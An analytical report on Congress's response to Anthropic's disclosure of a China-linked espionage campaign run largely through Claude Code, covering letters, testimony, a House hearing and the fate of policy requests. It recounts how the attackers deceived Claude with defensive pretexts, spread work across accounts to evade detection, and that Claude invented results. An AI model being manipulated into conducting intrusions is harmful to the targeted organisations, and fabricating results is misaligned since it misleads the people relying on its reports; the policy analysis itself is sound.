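Answers to several of these questions would have helped test Anthropic's account. The company had said only that it "coordinated with authorities", so a date and a list of agencies would have shown how quickly it went to the government and who took up the case. An answer about American targets would have filled the most obvious gap in the November 2025 report. An answer about similar cases could have shown whether the government was finding such attacks itself or learning of them from AI companies.

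Cairncross could have answered the last two questions, which were about plans, with generalities, but they concerned a real uncertainty. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the White House's AI Action Plan contained little about cybersecurity and that it was unclear how the subject fitted into the administration's AI strategy.

The senators described the campaign less carefully than the House chairmen did. They wrote that Claude had executed 80 to 90 percent of the operation "without any human involvement". They left out the word "tactical", which Anthropic's full report includes, and did not mention the human operators who had approved each move to a real attack. Their footnotes cite page numbers from the full report, but the web address leads to Anthropic's plain-language summary, which also omits "tactical".

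They also wrote that the operation "took place in mid-September 2025", but Anthropic had said only that it detected the operation then. This error affects their question about notification. The date Anthropic told the government would still have been useful, but anyone who counted the delay from mid-September would have missed whatever the attackers did before Anthropic detected them.

Cairncross's office did not immediately comment on the letter. Almost eleven months after the deadline, no reply appears to be public. He may have answered in private, and the government may have classified any information about intrusions into its own networks. Two senators acting alone could not force a public answer.

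The best public information on the senators' question about American targets is a partial answer from Anthropic, the company whose account they were trying to check. Graham's written statement to the House described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". If that description is complete, the group did not target any US government agency. It could still have attacked American government contractors, since some of them are global companies. Graham did not name the authorities that Anthropic had contacted.

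### What Chhabra told the Senate

Chhabra testified on 2 December to the Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee that covers East Asia, the Pacific and international cybersecurity policy. The hearing was about competition with China over AI, and the campaign took up about one of the 13 pages of his written statement. When the House letters went out, Axios had expected the hearing of 17 December to be the first at which an Anthropic executive would appear before Congress about the campaign.

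Chhabra mostly repeated the main findings of Anthropic's report, including its estimate of Claude's share of the tactical work and the corrected figure for the attack's speed. He said the group had turned Claude Code into "a largely autonomous cyberattack agent".

Chhabra left out most of what made the campaign look less impressive, including that Claude had invented results, that only a handful of the intrusions had succeeded and that the attackers had relied on widely available hacking tools. The House chairmen had included all three points in their letter six days earlier, although they wrote of "several" successful intrusions. Their summary of Anthropic's findings was more balanced than that of Anthropic's own witness, though Chhabra had less space for the subject and referred the senators to the published report.

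He concluded from the campaign that sophisticated hacking had become much easier and would continue to get easier. With the right setup, he said, attackers could use AI agents to do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers. He called the case "a harbinger, not an anomaly" and predicted that AI would also become central to intelligence and military operations. To counter the hacking threat, he proposed better AI for defenders, which Anthropic was working to provide.

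His main point to the senators was that access to advanced AI chips, and to the tools for making them, was the most important controllable factor in whether China could catch up with the United States. The campaign supports this only indirectly. GTG-1002 did not need advanced chips of its own, because it used an American model through accounts with an American company. Anthropic already prohibited the use of Claude from China, but the group got in anyway. The case is therefore better evidence that access bans are hard to enforce than that chip controls work.

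A stronger argument for Chhabra's position is that a Chinese group with an equally good model at home would not have needed Claude, and Anthropic could not then have noticed the attacks. Chip controls might delay China in building such a model. Chhabra did not make this argument in his statement. He argued more generally that China would gain advantages across national security if it equalled or overtook the United States in AI.

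Politics may have influenced Chhabra's emphasis. He had served in the Biden administration but faulted it for failing to act decisively enough to protect America's lead, and he praised export restrictions from Trump's first term. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* placed the testimony in the context of Anthropic's strained relations with the White House. David Sacks had attacked the company in October over its views on regulation, and Anthropic had since issued several statements aligning itself with the administration's AI policies. However, Chhabra also urged the administration to resist pressure to allow sales of another class of powerful chips to China, so he was not simply repeating its position.

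Chhabra's statement also did not mention any contact between Anthropic and the government over the campaign. Hassan and Ernst asked the White House about such contact the same day. As Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra could probably have told the two senators when the company first notified an agency.

### Asking companies and asking the government

The House committee wrote to the companies, while the two senators wrote to the government. The companies and the government had access to different facts. Anthropic had the account records and the instructions the attackers had typed, and it knew how its safeguards had responded. Government agencies were better placed to confirm who was behind the attacks and whether any American agency had been hit. Answers from both would have let Congress compare their accounts, for example of when Anthropic first gave a warning.

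| Recipient | Request | Reply due | Public outcome | Footnotes citing Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Testimony | 3 December 2025 | Logan Graham testified | 11 of 12 |
| Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud | Testimony | 3 December 2025 | Royal Hansen testified | 10 of 11 |
| Eddy Zervigon, Quantum Xchange | Testimony | 3 December 2025 | Zervigon testified | 10 of 11 |
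| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | Answers to six questions | 9 January 2026 | No public reply known | 8 of 9 |

The House committee obtained public testimony under oath within three weeks of sending its letters, but it had not told Anthropic what it needed to know, so the company could decide what to put in its prepared statement. The senators asked precise questions but had no hearing at which to press for answers. The two efforts would have worked better together. Anthropic could have answered the senators' question about notification as easily as Cairncross could, and it probably knew which of the targets were American. If the House chairmen had put those questions in their letter to Amodei, Graham could have brought the answers to the hearing.

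Both sets of letters relied heavily on Anthropic, as their footnotes show. The letter to Amodei has 12 footnotes. One cites Anthropic's November 2025 report in full, one cites a Wall Street Journal article, and the other ten read "Id at 1". In legal citation, "id." normally refers to the source cited immediately before, which would make the first of the ten a reference to the Journal. But the sentences these notes support mostly describe Anthropic's own findings and actions, so the chairmen almost certainly meant the report. On that reading, 11 of the 12 footnotes cite Anthropic. The Journal article appeared the day Anthropic released its report, so it is unlikely to reflect a separate investigation of the attacks.

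The senators offered no evidence of the campaign beyond Anthropic's account. Every footnote in their letter cites that account except one, which refers to the law that created Cairncross's office. None of the letters cites a victim, a government finding or any of the researchers who had questioned Anthropic's account.

Some of this was unavoidable, because little other evidence was public at the time and members asking for information have to start from what they already have. The senators at least directed their questions to someone who might have had independent knowledge, while the House chairmen sent theirs to Anthropic, the source of the story. The letter to Amodei has one more footnote than the letters to Kurian and Zervigon. The extra footnote cites Anthropic's own report to support the statement that Anthropic played a central role in detecting and disrupting the campaign.

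## The hearing of 17 December 2025

The House Homeland Security Committee's subcommittees on cybersecurity and oversight held a joint hearing from 10:01 a.m. to 12:35 p.m., with a break for floor votes. The title, "The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape", did not mention the espionage campaign. Ogles, who presided, said the purpose was to examine how the three technologies were changing cybersecurity.

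Six Republicans and seven Democrats attended, and four members of each party asked questions, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's official transcript. Garbarino, who had signed the invitations as chairman of the full committee, is not on the attendance list. Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the cybersecurity subcommittee, is on the list but does not speak in the transcript.

Ogles swore in four witnesses: Graham of Anthropic, Hansen of Google, Zervigon of Quantum Xchange and the investor Michael Coates. All worked in private industry, and none spoke for a federal agency or an organisation that GTG-1002 had attacked. The committee had not invited any of the researchers who doubted Anthropic's report. Thompson, the full committee's senior Democrat, wrote in his statement that he hoped to question CISA officials soon. Brecheen said that many members "feel really unqualified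 to be in these discussions".

### Graham's account of the campaign

Graham filed a written statement and summarised it aloud in about five minutes. Much of the statement came from Anthropic's November report, but he added several facts.

Most usefully, Graham wrote that Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' "first confirmed offensive activity". Anthropic had previously said only that it detected the operation in mid-September, so the first confirmed attacks must have come in the first half of that month. The attackers may have started earlier, since Graham referred only to confirmed activity. Anthropic banned accounts over the ten days after it detected the campaign, so some of the attackers may have been able to use Claude for more than three weeks.

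Graham also said that Anthropic runs classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise hacking activity, and YARA rules, which search for known patterns of malicious code or behaviour. One of these systems raised an alarm about the campaign, and people began to investigate. He said the attackers had spread their work over many accounts, each using a separate instance of Claude for one part of an attack, and had connected through a private network that hid their location.

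He preliminarily estimated that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, had given CyberScoop a similar figure in November. Neither man explained how Anthropic had arrived at these figures.

Graham stated Anthropic's best-known estimate more broadly each time he repeated it. Anthropic had estimated in its report that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work, which excluded choosing the targets and building the framework. Graham wrote that Claude had automated that share of the campaign's "tasks", and then told the subcommittees that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work that had previously required humans. A member who only heard the spoken version would not have known about the exclusions.

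Graham's written statement gave reasons for blaming China, which Anthropic's report had not done. Most of them matched what Klein had told CyberScoop about the targets, working hours and holidays, and the one new detail was that the operators also stopped for lunch. The technical evidence came from the hidden network that the attackers used to reach their Claude accounts, but Graham did not say whether earlier Chinese operations had used it. He also said that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group, whereas the report had said the Chinese state did, and he did not explain the change.

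Graham testified under oath, which made him answerable for his honesty but did not let the committee check Anthropic's evidence. He was more forthcoming about the campaign's weaknesses than Chhabra had been in the Senate. He wrote that Claude had often invented results, that it still needed human approval at key points and that the attackers had used no fundamentally new techniques. The only weakness he repeated in his spoken summary was that the attacks had succeeded in just a handful of cases.

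### What Graham asked for

Graham called for immediate action. He wanted the government to test AI models quickly for abilities that affect national security, and Congress to write CAISI's testing role into law and expand it. He stated in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025) that Anthropic received no payment under its existing agreement with CAISI and had received no federal grants or contracts related to the subject of his testimony.

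He next asked for stronger channels for frontier developers and the government to share threat intelligence, modelled on those that already serve critical infrastructure such as power and water. Finally, he asked that industry make AI models more useful to defenders and give defenders access to them, which was already part of Anthropic's business. None of these proposals would have required a developer to report misuse of its models.

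Graham also argued for keeping advanced chips from China, and gave a reason Chhabra had left out two weeks earlier. Because the Chinese operators had to use an American model, he wrote, Anthropic could catch them and tell the US government about the threat. If China has equally good models of its own, "we simply won't see the attacks coming." This argument depends on the attackers having chosen Claude because they had nothing as good at home. The passage also showed that the US government was among the "authorities" Anthropic had mentioned in November, but Graham did not say which agency the company had told, or when.

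### The other three witnesses

Hansen said that Google had found malware that calls on an AI model while it runs, for example to rewrite its own code and avoid detection. He told the subcommittees that adversaries were "deploying" such malware in active operations. In *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, Hansen (2025) had written more cautiously that they were "experimenting with" it. To counter the threat, he proposed giving defenders the same kind of automation, and he described CodeMender, a Google AI agent that repairs software flaws. He repeatedly compared defenders without AI to the cobbler's children who have no shoes.

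Zervigon spoke almost entirely about quantum computing. He asked Congress to fund the government's move to encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break, and to set earlier deadlines for it. His company sells products for that purpose, and he presented its work for Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), as a model for other agencies.

Coates argued that AI was reducing the time, money and skill that an attack requires, while defenders remained slow. According to figures he cited from the telecommunications company Verizon, organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the devices at the edge of their networks, but attackers could exploit known flaws on a mass scale within a median of five days. He also cited the university experiment with ARTEMIS, so members heard at least one piece of evidence about AI agents that did not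 come from Anthropic.

### Magaziner and Luttrell on the attack

Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked the hardest questions about the campaign. He asked Graham to confirm that Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice it, to explain why, and to say how the company could detect similar attacks faster. Graham first pointed out that Anthropic had ultimately detected and disrupted the attack, then described the attackers' hidden network and how they had deceived Claude.

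This explained the delay in general terms, but not which safeguards had failed. Magaziner interrupted before Graham reached the question about faster detection. Graham answered that question briefly in his written statement, saying that Anthropic had improved its classifiers and was building prototypes of a system to detect autonomous attacks early.

In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, a commentary for the cybersecurity training organisation SANS Institute, Lee called two weeks a fast response to such a complex case. He was more concerned about how much an AI agent could do in that time. In Anthropic's example, getting from first scan to foothold took up to four hours. At that pace, an agent could complete more than twenty such sequences one after another in ten nine-hour working days, and the attackers worked on several targets at once.

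Magaziner then asked whether the attackers had simply told Claude to help them protect themselves, so that it revealed the weaknesses they wanted to exploit. Graham said that this was one part of it and a key issue in cybersecurity. Magaziner thought that any request for an AI model to find vulnerabilities should raise an instant flag. But legitimate defenders routinely ask for the same thing, and Anthropic sells Claude to them for that purpose. A flag need not block the user, however, so Magaziner could reasonably have asked how many such requests Anthropic reviewed. Company officials had told CyberScoop that they relied mostly on external monitoring of users' behaviour to catch malicious activity, rather than on guardrails inside the model.

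Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether a human or software had found the attack. Graham said that automated detection had come first and had triggered a human investigation. Luttrell then asked what would happen once AI removed people from that process. Graham replied that he was "enormously optimistic" about using AI for the task, which did not answer the question. Hansen was more concrete, saying that Google had used earlier forms of AI to protect Gmail and other products for almost a decade, with no humans involved.

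Luttrell also asked whether the attackers were still "lying in wait" inside the program, watching how Anthropic fixed the problem. Graham replied that nobody had broken into Anthropic, but agreed that sophisticated groups were preparing to exploit the next model. The question better suited the victims' networks, where intruders might have remained, because Anthropic had reported evidence that GTG-1002 handed its continuing access to other teams. No member asked Graham whether the victims had removed the intruders.

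### What DHS knew and who was in charge

Brecheen asked Graham which part of DHS had worked with Anthropic, so that the committee could thank its staff. The answer would have shown which office, if any, had handled the case, but Graham said he was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up.

Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked what DHS and CISA could see when someone misused an AI tool in a cyberattack. Graham said he was not familiar with that either, and repeated that industry and government should share information. Strong agreed and moved on to cloud computing.

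These two questions were the closest that members came to asking what Hassan and Ernst had asked the White House two weeks earlier. Neither was answered, because the committee had accepted Graham in place of Amodei and had not told Anthropic in advance what it wanted to know. Graham had little reason to know which officials his colleagues had called in September.

Luttrell also complained that the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense shared the job of protecting the country's communications but passed responsibility to one another, and that he could not find anybody "running point". He asked Zervigon and Hansen whom they dealt with. Zervigon praised Customs and Border Protection, his company's customer, and Hansen said that Google worked with all three departments and others. Neither named a lead agency, which suggests that Luttrell's complaint had some merit. But he was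 asking about networks and undersea cables, so the exchange did not establish which agency would be responsible for dealing with the misuse of an AI agent.

### Chips, immigration and rules for AI

President Trump had recently agreed to let the American chipmaker Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China, and two Democrats used the campaign to attack the decision. Shri Thanedar of Michigan asked Graham whether the chips would help China threaten the United States. Graham said that Chinese developers with similar computing power could train models at least as capable at hacking as American ones, and that attacks would then be harder to detect. Magaziner invited anyone in the room to defend the sale, and nobody did. Coates agreed with his concern, because American companies can build safeguards into their own models but not into China's.

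No Republican asked about the sale. Ogles said later that the country needed to pause and work out what to share and what to hold back, but that the hearing was probably not the place to discuss it. He may have wanted to avoid criticising the President in public, or may have been thinking of classified information.

Thanedar spent the rest of his first round on skilled immigration. He asked the witnesses whether their companies depended on immigrants, what percentage of their staff were immigrants, and whether the administration's policies had made it harder to keep them. Graham and Hansen said the subject was outside their responsibilities, but Graham said his team needed to hire the best people from around the world. Thanedar, the senior Democrat on the oversight subcommittee, asked Anthropic nothing about how the attack had happened, though the supply of experts does affect cybersecurity.

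Magaziner used the last of his time to ask what rules would ensure that commercial AI products had adequate safeguards, and suggested that the country should set a baseline. Hansen described the voluntary guidelines in Google's Secure AI Framework and an industry coalition that shares ways to apply them. He did not say whether any baseline should be compulsory, and no other witness spoke before Magaziner's time ran out. In his written statement, Graham supported "light-touch" rules under which the largest developers would disclose how they assess national security risks, what tests they run and what the results are.

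LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, said Trump had signed an executive order to overturn state AI laws deemed burdensome, and asked Coates about the risks of leaving AI unregulated. Coates wanted clear rules and transparency but named no such risks. He mostly warned that a patchwork of state laws could hold back American companies. McIver moved on to workers' skills without putting the question to Graham, whose company had just dealt with a serious misuse of its product.

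Axios' *Congress wakes up to AI cyber threat* (2025), published the same day, concluded that members of both parties were still figuring out how regulating AI threats would work. LaCasse's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reported that nobody had put forward concrete legislative proposals. This was nearly right, since nobody proposed a law about the misuse of AI agents, but Thanedar called for a ten-year extension of the 2015 information-sharing law and McIver mentioned her own bill on training workers for an economy shaped by AI.

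### Information sharing and Ogles's working group

The witnesses agreed most about sharing information. Strong asked all four what DHS and CISA should do first if money was short. Graham and Coates both put information sharing first. Graham added that someone should identify which infrastructure needed protection, and Coates that agencies should adopt autonomous defences. Hansen wanted the government to replace old technology, and Zervigon wanted it to protect its busiest data connections. Troy Carter, a Louisiana Democrat, asked Graham whether he was comfortable with the rate of sharing. Graham said it "should always happen faster and more" but did not assess the current rate.

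Lee was unimpressed by this consensus. He argued that information sharing helps people coordinate, while AI-driven attacks move faster than people can. He added that the early stages of such an attack may take place inside an AI company's systems, where the target cannot see them. That strengthens the case for sharing, because only the AI company can warn the target at that stage. But Lee was right that a warning is of limited use to an organisation that needs a month to fix a flaw. He wanted defenders to have AI tools that work at the attackers' speed, and legal protection for using them in good faith. He also supported renewing the 2015 law.

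Thanedar asked the whole panel how important a long-term renewal of that law was. Coates called renewal critical, and Hansen supported it. Graham did not reply. He had made threat-intelligence sharing one of his three requests, but he had not mentioned the law in his written statement. He was the only witness who could have said whether the law mattered in practice, and a member could have asked him whether its six-week lapse that autumn had affected what Anthropic shared.

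At the end of the hearing, Ogles proposed an outside working group, with members from both parties, that would report back to Congress. He did not specify who would serve on it, its timetable or its task. He said that promises to share information would be "all platitudes" if nobody held the conversations, and he promised to contact each witness personally and take their calls.

### What members asked about

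Members asked 47 questions at the hearing, 27 from Republicans and 20 from Democrats. The questions are counted here to show how much of the hearing was about the campaign. Each time a member stopped for an answer and a witness replied counts as one question. If a member asked several things in one speech, or several witnesses answered the same question, it counts as one, under its main subject. The count excludes courtesies and checks on names.

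| Subject | Questions | Asked by |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber threats and defence in general | 7 | Ogles, Brecheen, Luttrell, Strong, Carter |
| What federal agencies do or should do | 6 | Brecheen, Luttrell, Strong |
| Sharing threat information | 5 | Ogles, Brecheen, Carter, Thanedar |
| The campaign itself | 4 | Magaziner, Luttrell |
| Skilled immigration | 4 | Thanedar |
| Data centres and electricity | 4 | McIver, Strong, Luttrell |
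| Quantum computing, encryption and stored data | 4 | Strong, Ogles |
| Chip sales to China | 2 | Thanedar, Magaziner |
| Rules for AI | 2 | Magaziner, McIver |
| Bias in AI tools | 2 | Carter |
| Skills and universities | 2 | McIver, Strong |
| Cooperation with allies | 2 | Carter, Ogles |
| Open invitations to comment | 2 | Brecheen, Ogles |
| Cloud computing | 1 | Strong |

Only four of the 47 questions were about what had happened in the campaign or how Anthropic had found it, the same number as on immigration. Magaziner and Luttrell each asked two. How to classify some of the other questions is debatable. The total would be seven, or about 15 percent, if it included Ogles's first question, on whether the incident was an early warning, and the questions about DHS from Brecheen and Strong.

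The number is low partly because the hearing's title was broad, which gave members good reason to ask Zervigon about encryption and Hansen about the cloud. But members put 13 questions to Graham alone, and most of those were about what should happen next.

The committee's majority also gave the facts of the attack little attention in its own account of the day. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Examine Ways to Combat Emerging Cyber Threats* (2025) quoted one exchange each from Brecheen, Ogles and Strong, about using AI for defence, the future of cybersecurity and the cloud. It omitted Magaziner's questions about the two weeks and Luttrell's about who had found the attack.

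### What nobody asked

No member asked when Anthropic had first told the US government about the campaign, or which agency it had told. Hassan and Ernst had already asked about the timing in their public letter, so the House members did not even have to think of the question themselves. They also left out several other questions that Anthropic was better placed than anyone to answer:

- How many intrusions succeeded, and what did the attackers take?
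- Were any of the targets American?
- How did a group in China open so many accounts with a company that bars users there?
- How did Anthropic calculate that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work?
- Had any government agency examined Anthropic's evidence and reached the same conclusion about China?

Graham may not have known all the answers, and Anthropic may have promised its customers or the authorities to keep some of them confidential. He could have said so, or offered to answer in private. Even a refusal would have shown the committee which questions to pursue.

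Members had time for more questions, because Ogles ended the hearing 25 minutes before the 1 p.m. finish scheduled by the House Homeland Security Committee. After the first round and some brief second turns, he said they could be less formal and have more of a conversation. He asked six more questions, including how soon China would have a powerful quantum computer, where the weak points in Google's systems were and how cooperation with European partners and Israel was going. He also invited the witnesses to name the right question if members had failed to ask it. None of them suggested asking when Anthropic told the government.

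### Claims of an attack on the United States

Several members described the campaign as an attack on their country. Magaziner said China had just launched the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country", and later said it had attacked "U.S. organizations". Ogles told Graham Anthropic's report showed an intentional attack to undermine the United States. Two days earlier, in the House Homeland Security Committee's announcement of the hearing, Brecheen had spoken of China using AI to spread its influence "on U.S. soil".

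Graham's written statement, which members had in front of them, described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well have been American, so Magaziner could have been right about US organisations, but he had no public evidence for it. Graham did not correct Magaziner or Ogles, and neither asked him whether the description was accurate.

Coates, one of the witnesses, made the same claim. He wrote in his statement that the attackers had gone after "multiple targets across the United States", and cited Anthropic's report, which does not say so. In his commentary after the hearing, Lee put the number at "approximately 30 US targets". He also repeated the figure of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had corrected a month earlier.

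Magaziner's phrase "first-ever AI-powered cyber attack" was also too broad. Anthropic had claimed only that the attack was the first with so little human involvement, and Hansen had told the same hearing about other malware that used AI. Luttrell said that AI had reduced "hundreds of attackers" to two or three, but Graham estimated that AI let one operator do the work of ten people.

Press coverage of the hearing contained some errors. CyberScoop quoted Graham as saying of the campaign that "the proof of concept is there". Those were Brecheen's words, so the misquotation presented a politician's judgement as an expert's. LaCasse reported Graham as saying that the attackers' activity would have been flagged earlier if the security features had recognised that they were in China. Graham does not say this in the transcript, though the idea is plausible.

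### The written questions

Members could still have filled these gaps with written questions for the record. The printed hearing includes such questions from only one member, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat who had attended but not spoken. He sent seven questions to the four witnesses. The three for Hansen were about cloud computing, and the other four, including the only one for Graham, were about quantum computing. Zervigon's reply refers to a letter from the committee dated 12 February 2026, eight weeks after the hearing.

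Walkinshaw asked Graham how to keep AI models safe and secure as computing moved beyond today's graphics processors to quantum machines. Graham again asked Congress to make CAISI permanent by law and to set up formal channels for sharing threat intelligence. His third recommendation had previously been tools for defenders, but now it was stronger export controls on advanced computing, which he called "the single most important structural safeguard we have". He did not use the word "quantum" in his answer. He mentioned the campaign once, as proof that attackers were already probing frontier models, and gave no new facts about it.

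## What became of the hearing's requests and promises

Witnesses and members made many requests at the hearing of 17 December 2025, but Congress did not enact any of the main ones in full over the next year. It renewed the 2015 information-sharing law for a few months at a time instead of the ten years that Thanedar had wanted. The Trump administration had set its policy on chip exports and state AI rules without Congress before the hearing.

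| Request or promise | Who made it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law | Thanedar | Congress passed short extensions only; the latest ends on 11 December |
| A permanent legal basis for CAISI | Graham | Not law; CAISI signed more voluntary agreements |
| A formal channel for AI developers to share threat intelligence | Graham | Graham was still asking for it in 2026 |
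| Limits on selling H200 chips to China | Thanedar, Magaziner | The executive allowed sales; a House committee backed a bill to let Congress block them |
| Baseline safeguards for commercial AI | Magaziner | No federal baseline; California has a reporting law |
| Disclosure of the AI models inside purchased software | Coates | Two House committees investigated Chinese models |
| An outside working group | Ogles | No mention in the witnesses' later written answers |

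### The 2015 information-sharing law

At the time of the hearing, the law's protections were due to end on 30 January 2026. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, had advised companies to prepare for another lapse. On 22 January the House narrowly passed a Department of Homeland Security funding bill that would have extended the law through September. Democrats had objected to the bill because it funded Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). The protections lapsed again for a few days, until Trump signed H.R. 7148, a wider spending act that included the renewal, on 3 February.

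That act renewed the law until 30 September 2026 and made no other substantive change to it, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. A legal briefing, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), says the renewal also applied retroactively from the original expiry in September 2025. If so, the law now covers anything Anthropic shared about the espionage campaign during the six-week lapse that autumn. But a company deciding in October 2025 whether to share evidence could not have known that Congress would make the renewal retroactive.

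The next extension also came in a stopgap funding bill, H.R. 6500, which moved the law's expiry date to 11 December. The Senate voted 90 to 6 for it on 8 August 2026 (Bright Defense, *CISA 2015 Faces September 30 Expiration*, 2026), and the House had approved the extension by early September (Alger, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, 2026). On 8 December, House members introduced another stopgap bill. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reported that it would fund the government until 19 March and extend the law again. Both chambers still had to pass it.

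The votes on these bills are a poor guide to support for the law itself. A member who opposed the January bill may have objected to immigration enforcement, and many of the 90 senators who voted yes in August probably did so to keep the government open.

The ten-year version has stalled in the Senate, mainly because of Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he would support a long renewal if Congress also adopted his free speech amendment, which would make it illegal for the government to pressure social media companies into restricting what people say. Paul gave the example of FBI agents visiting Twitter and Facebook. Starks (2026) wrote in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that Paul's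 main target was the past conduct of CISA, the agency that shares its initials with the law.

Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the agency with the law. The two are separate, since the law concerns data on cyber threats and Paul's amendment concerns online speech. But Paul may understand the difference and see a bill that most of his colleagues want as a way to get his amendment passed.

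The dispute does not follow party lines. Trump's own cyber officials have asked for a simple extension, and in 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for Garbarino's bill to renew the law through 2035 with some changes. As of October 2026, the full House had not voted on it. Peters has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would also renew the law through fiscal year 2035. One would leave the law as it is, and the other would protect companies that shared information during the 2025 lapse. All three bills predate Anthropic's disclosure, so none was a response to the hearing.

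Supporters have also tried to attach the renewal to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. The House version for fiscal year 2027, H.R. 8800, includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the leaders of the two Armed Services committees to keep the extension in the final text. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed", which leaves defenders less time to warn one another. Thanedar had made a similar argument at the hearing.

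How much the uncertainty has hurt sharing is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that companies could not make long-term plans for sharing information lawfully. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, made the same complaint. But Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. That would matter for AI developers, because many are newer to this kind of exchange than banks or security firms.

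Daniel also disagreed with the business groups about what Congress should do. He wanted a medium-term renewal of the existing law, to give members time to update it for AI. He thought the law's definitions could already cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would benefit from explicitly mentioning threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a rival's model without permission. Congress could amend a ten-year renewal later, but members would have no deadline forcing them to do so.

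The November elections may end the stalemate. Democrats will control the Senate next year, and Matishak reported that Hassan, who co-sponsored Peters's original ten-year bill, was expected to lead Paul's committee. As chair, she would also have much more power to pursue the questions about the espionage campaign that she and Ernst sent to the National Cyber Director.

### CAISI and a channel for AI developers

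Graham's first request was for Congress to write CAISI's role into law. The Commerce Department set up CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 without a law specifically authorising it, so an administration can change the centre's priorities or close it. The Trump administration has already renamed it. Committees in both chambers approved bills in 2024 that would have given such a centre a legal basis, but neither bill became law.

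Graham told the subcommittees in writing that CAISI's tests helped Anthropic understand the national security implications of its models and launch commercial models "more rapidly and with enhanced confidence". Anthropic therefore had both a security reason and a business reason to want the centre to last. In his written answer to Walkinshaw in 2026, Graham also asked Congress to pay for new testing methods that could keep up with new abilities.

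In May 2026 the executive branch extended the testing programme through agreements that gave CAISI more models to examine, but not the permanence that Graham wanted. The frontier AI bills of late 2026 would go further than he had asked by creating a federal regulator, but none had become law by early December.

Graham's second request was for a formal channel for threat intelligence. At the hearing, Hansen mentioned a model for this, the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies in one industry, such as energy or health care, warn one another about attacks. The White House had proposed such a centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, before Anthropic discovered the campaign. In 2026 Graham was still asking Congress to "establish formal channels", which suggests that the proposal had not yet given Anthropic what it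 wanted.

The 2015 law protects companies that share information, while a channel would give them a known place to send it and people ready to use it. Brecheen could not find out which part of the department had worked with Anthropic, which shows why a channel could help.

The government would also need enough staff to act on the reports. Thompson wrote in his statement for the hearing that CISA had lost hundreds of employees in 2025. Ten months later, Daniel told Roll Call that the agency was sending out fewer alerts, which he attributed to lower "staffing and dollars". The White House had asked for deeper cuts. Even if a new channel let an AI developer send a warning within minutes, the agency could take a long time to pass it on.

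### Chip sales to China

Magaziner wanted the government to hold back Nvidia's H200 chips at least until it could verify that China would not use them for attacks on the United States. He said Congress needed to find a way to deal with the sale. Trump had announced it on 8 December 2025, nine days before the hearing, on condition that the US government receive 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its policy to match and began considering applications to export such chips to China case by case. It had previously presumed it would refuse them.

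Neither step required a vote, because Congress has delegated export licensing to the executive. Congressional negotiators had also just left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill for fiscal year 2026. The act would have limited that power by requiring chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China.

The strongest response in Congress came from outside the Homeland Security Committee. On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875, sponsored by the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast of Florida. The bill would let Congress review proposed sales of advanced chips to China and block them by joint resolution, much as it can with major arms sales. No Republican had questioned the H200 decision at the December hearing, but the size of the majority suggests that Republican members were more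 worried about the sales than they had appeared there.

The committee's vote did not change the licensing rules. Even if the bill became law, Congress would struggle to stop a sale that the President wanted. He could veto a joint resolution blocking the sale, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

Congress had been arguing about chip exports for years, and the H200 announcement gave members a reason to act whether or not anyone had misused Claude, so the hearing should not be credited with the vote. Graham's testimony did give critics of the sale another argument, that with better chips, China could build hacking models that no American company could monitor. In his later written answer to Walkinshaw, Graham said that the logic of export controls extended to any hardware that could help an adversary develop or run frontier AI.

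### Safeguards, state laws and the executive order

Magaziner had suggested a national baseline of safeguards for commercial AI products. Ogles also spoke of the need to "put up the guardrails", but did not say what they should be. Congress had not enacted a federal baseline by early December 2026. Some states had gone further, one of them before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign.

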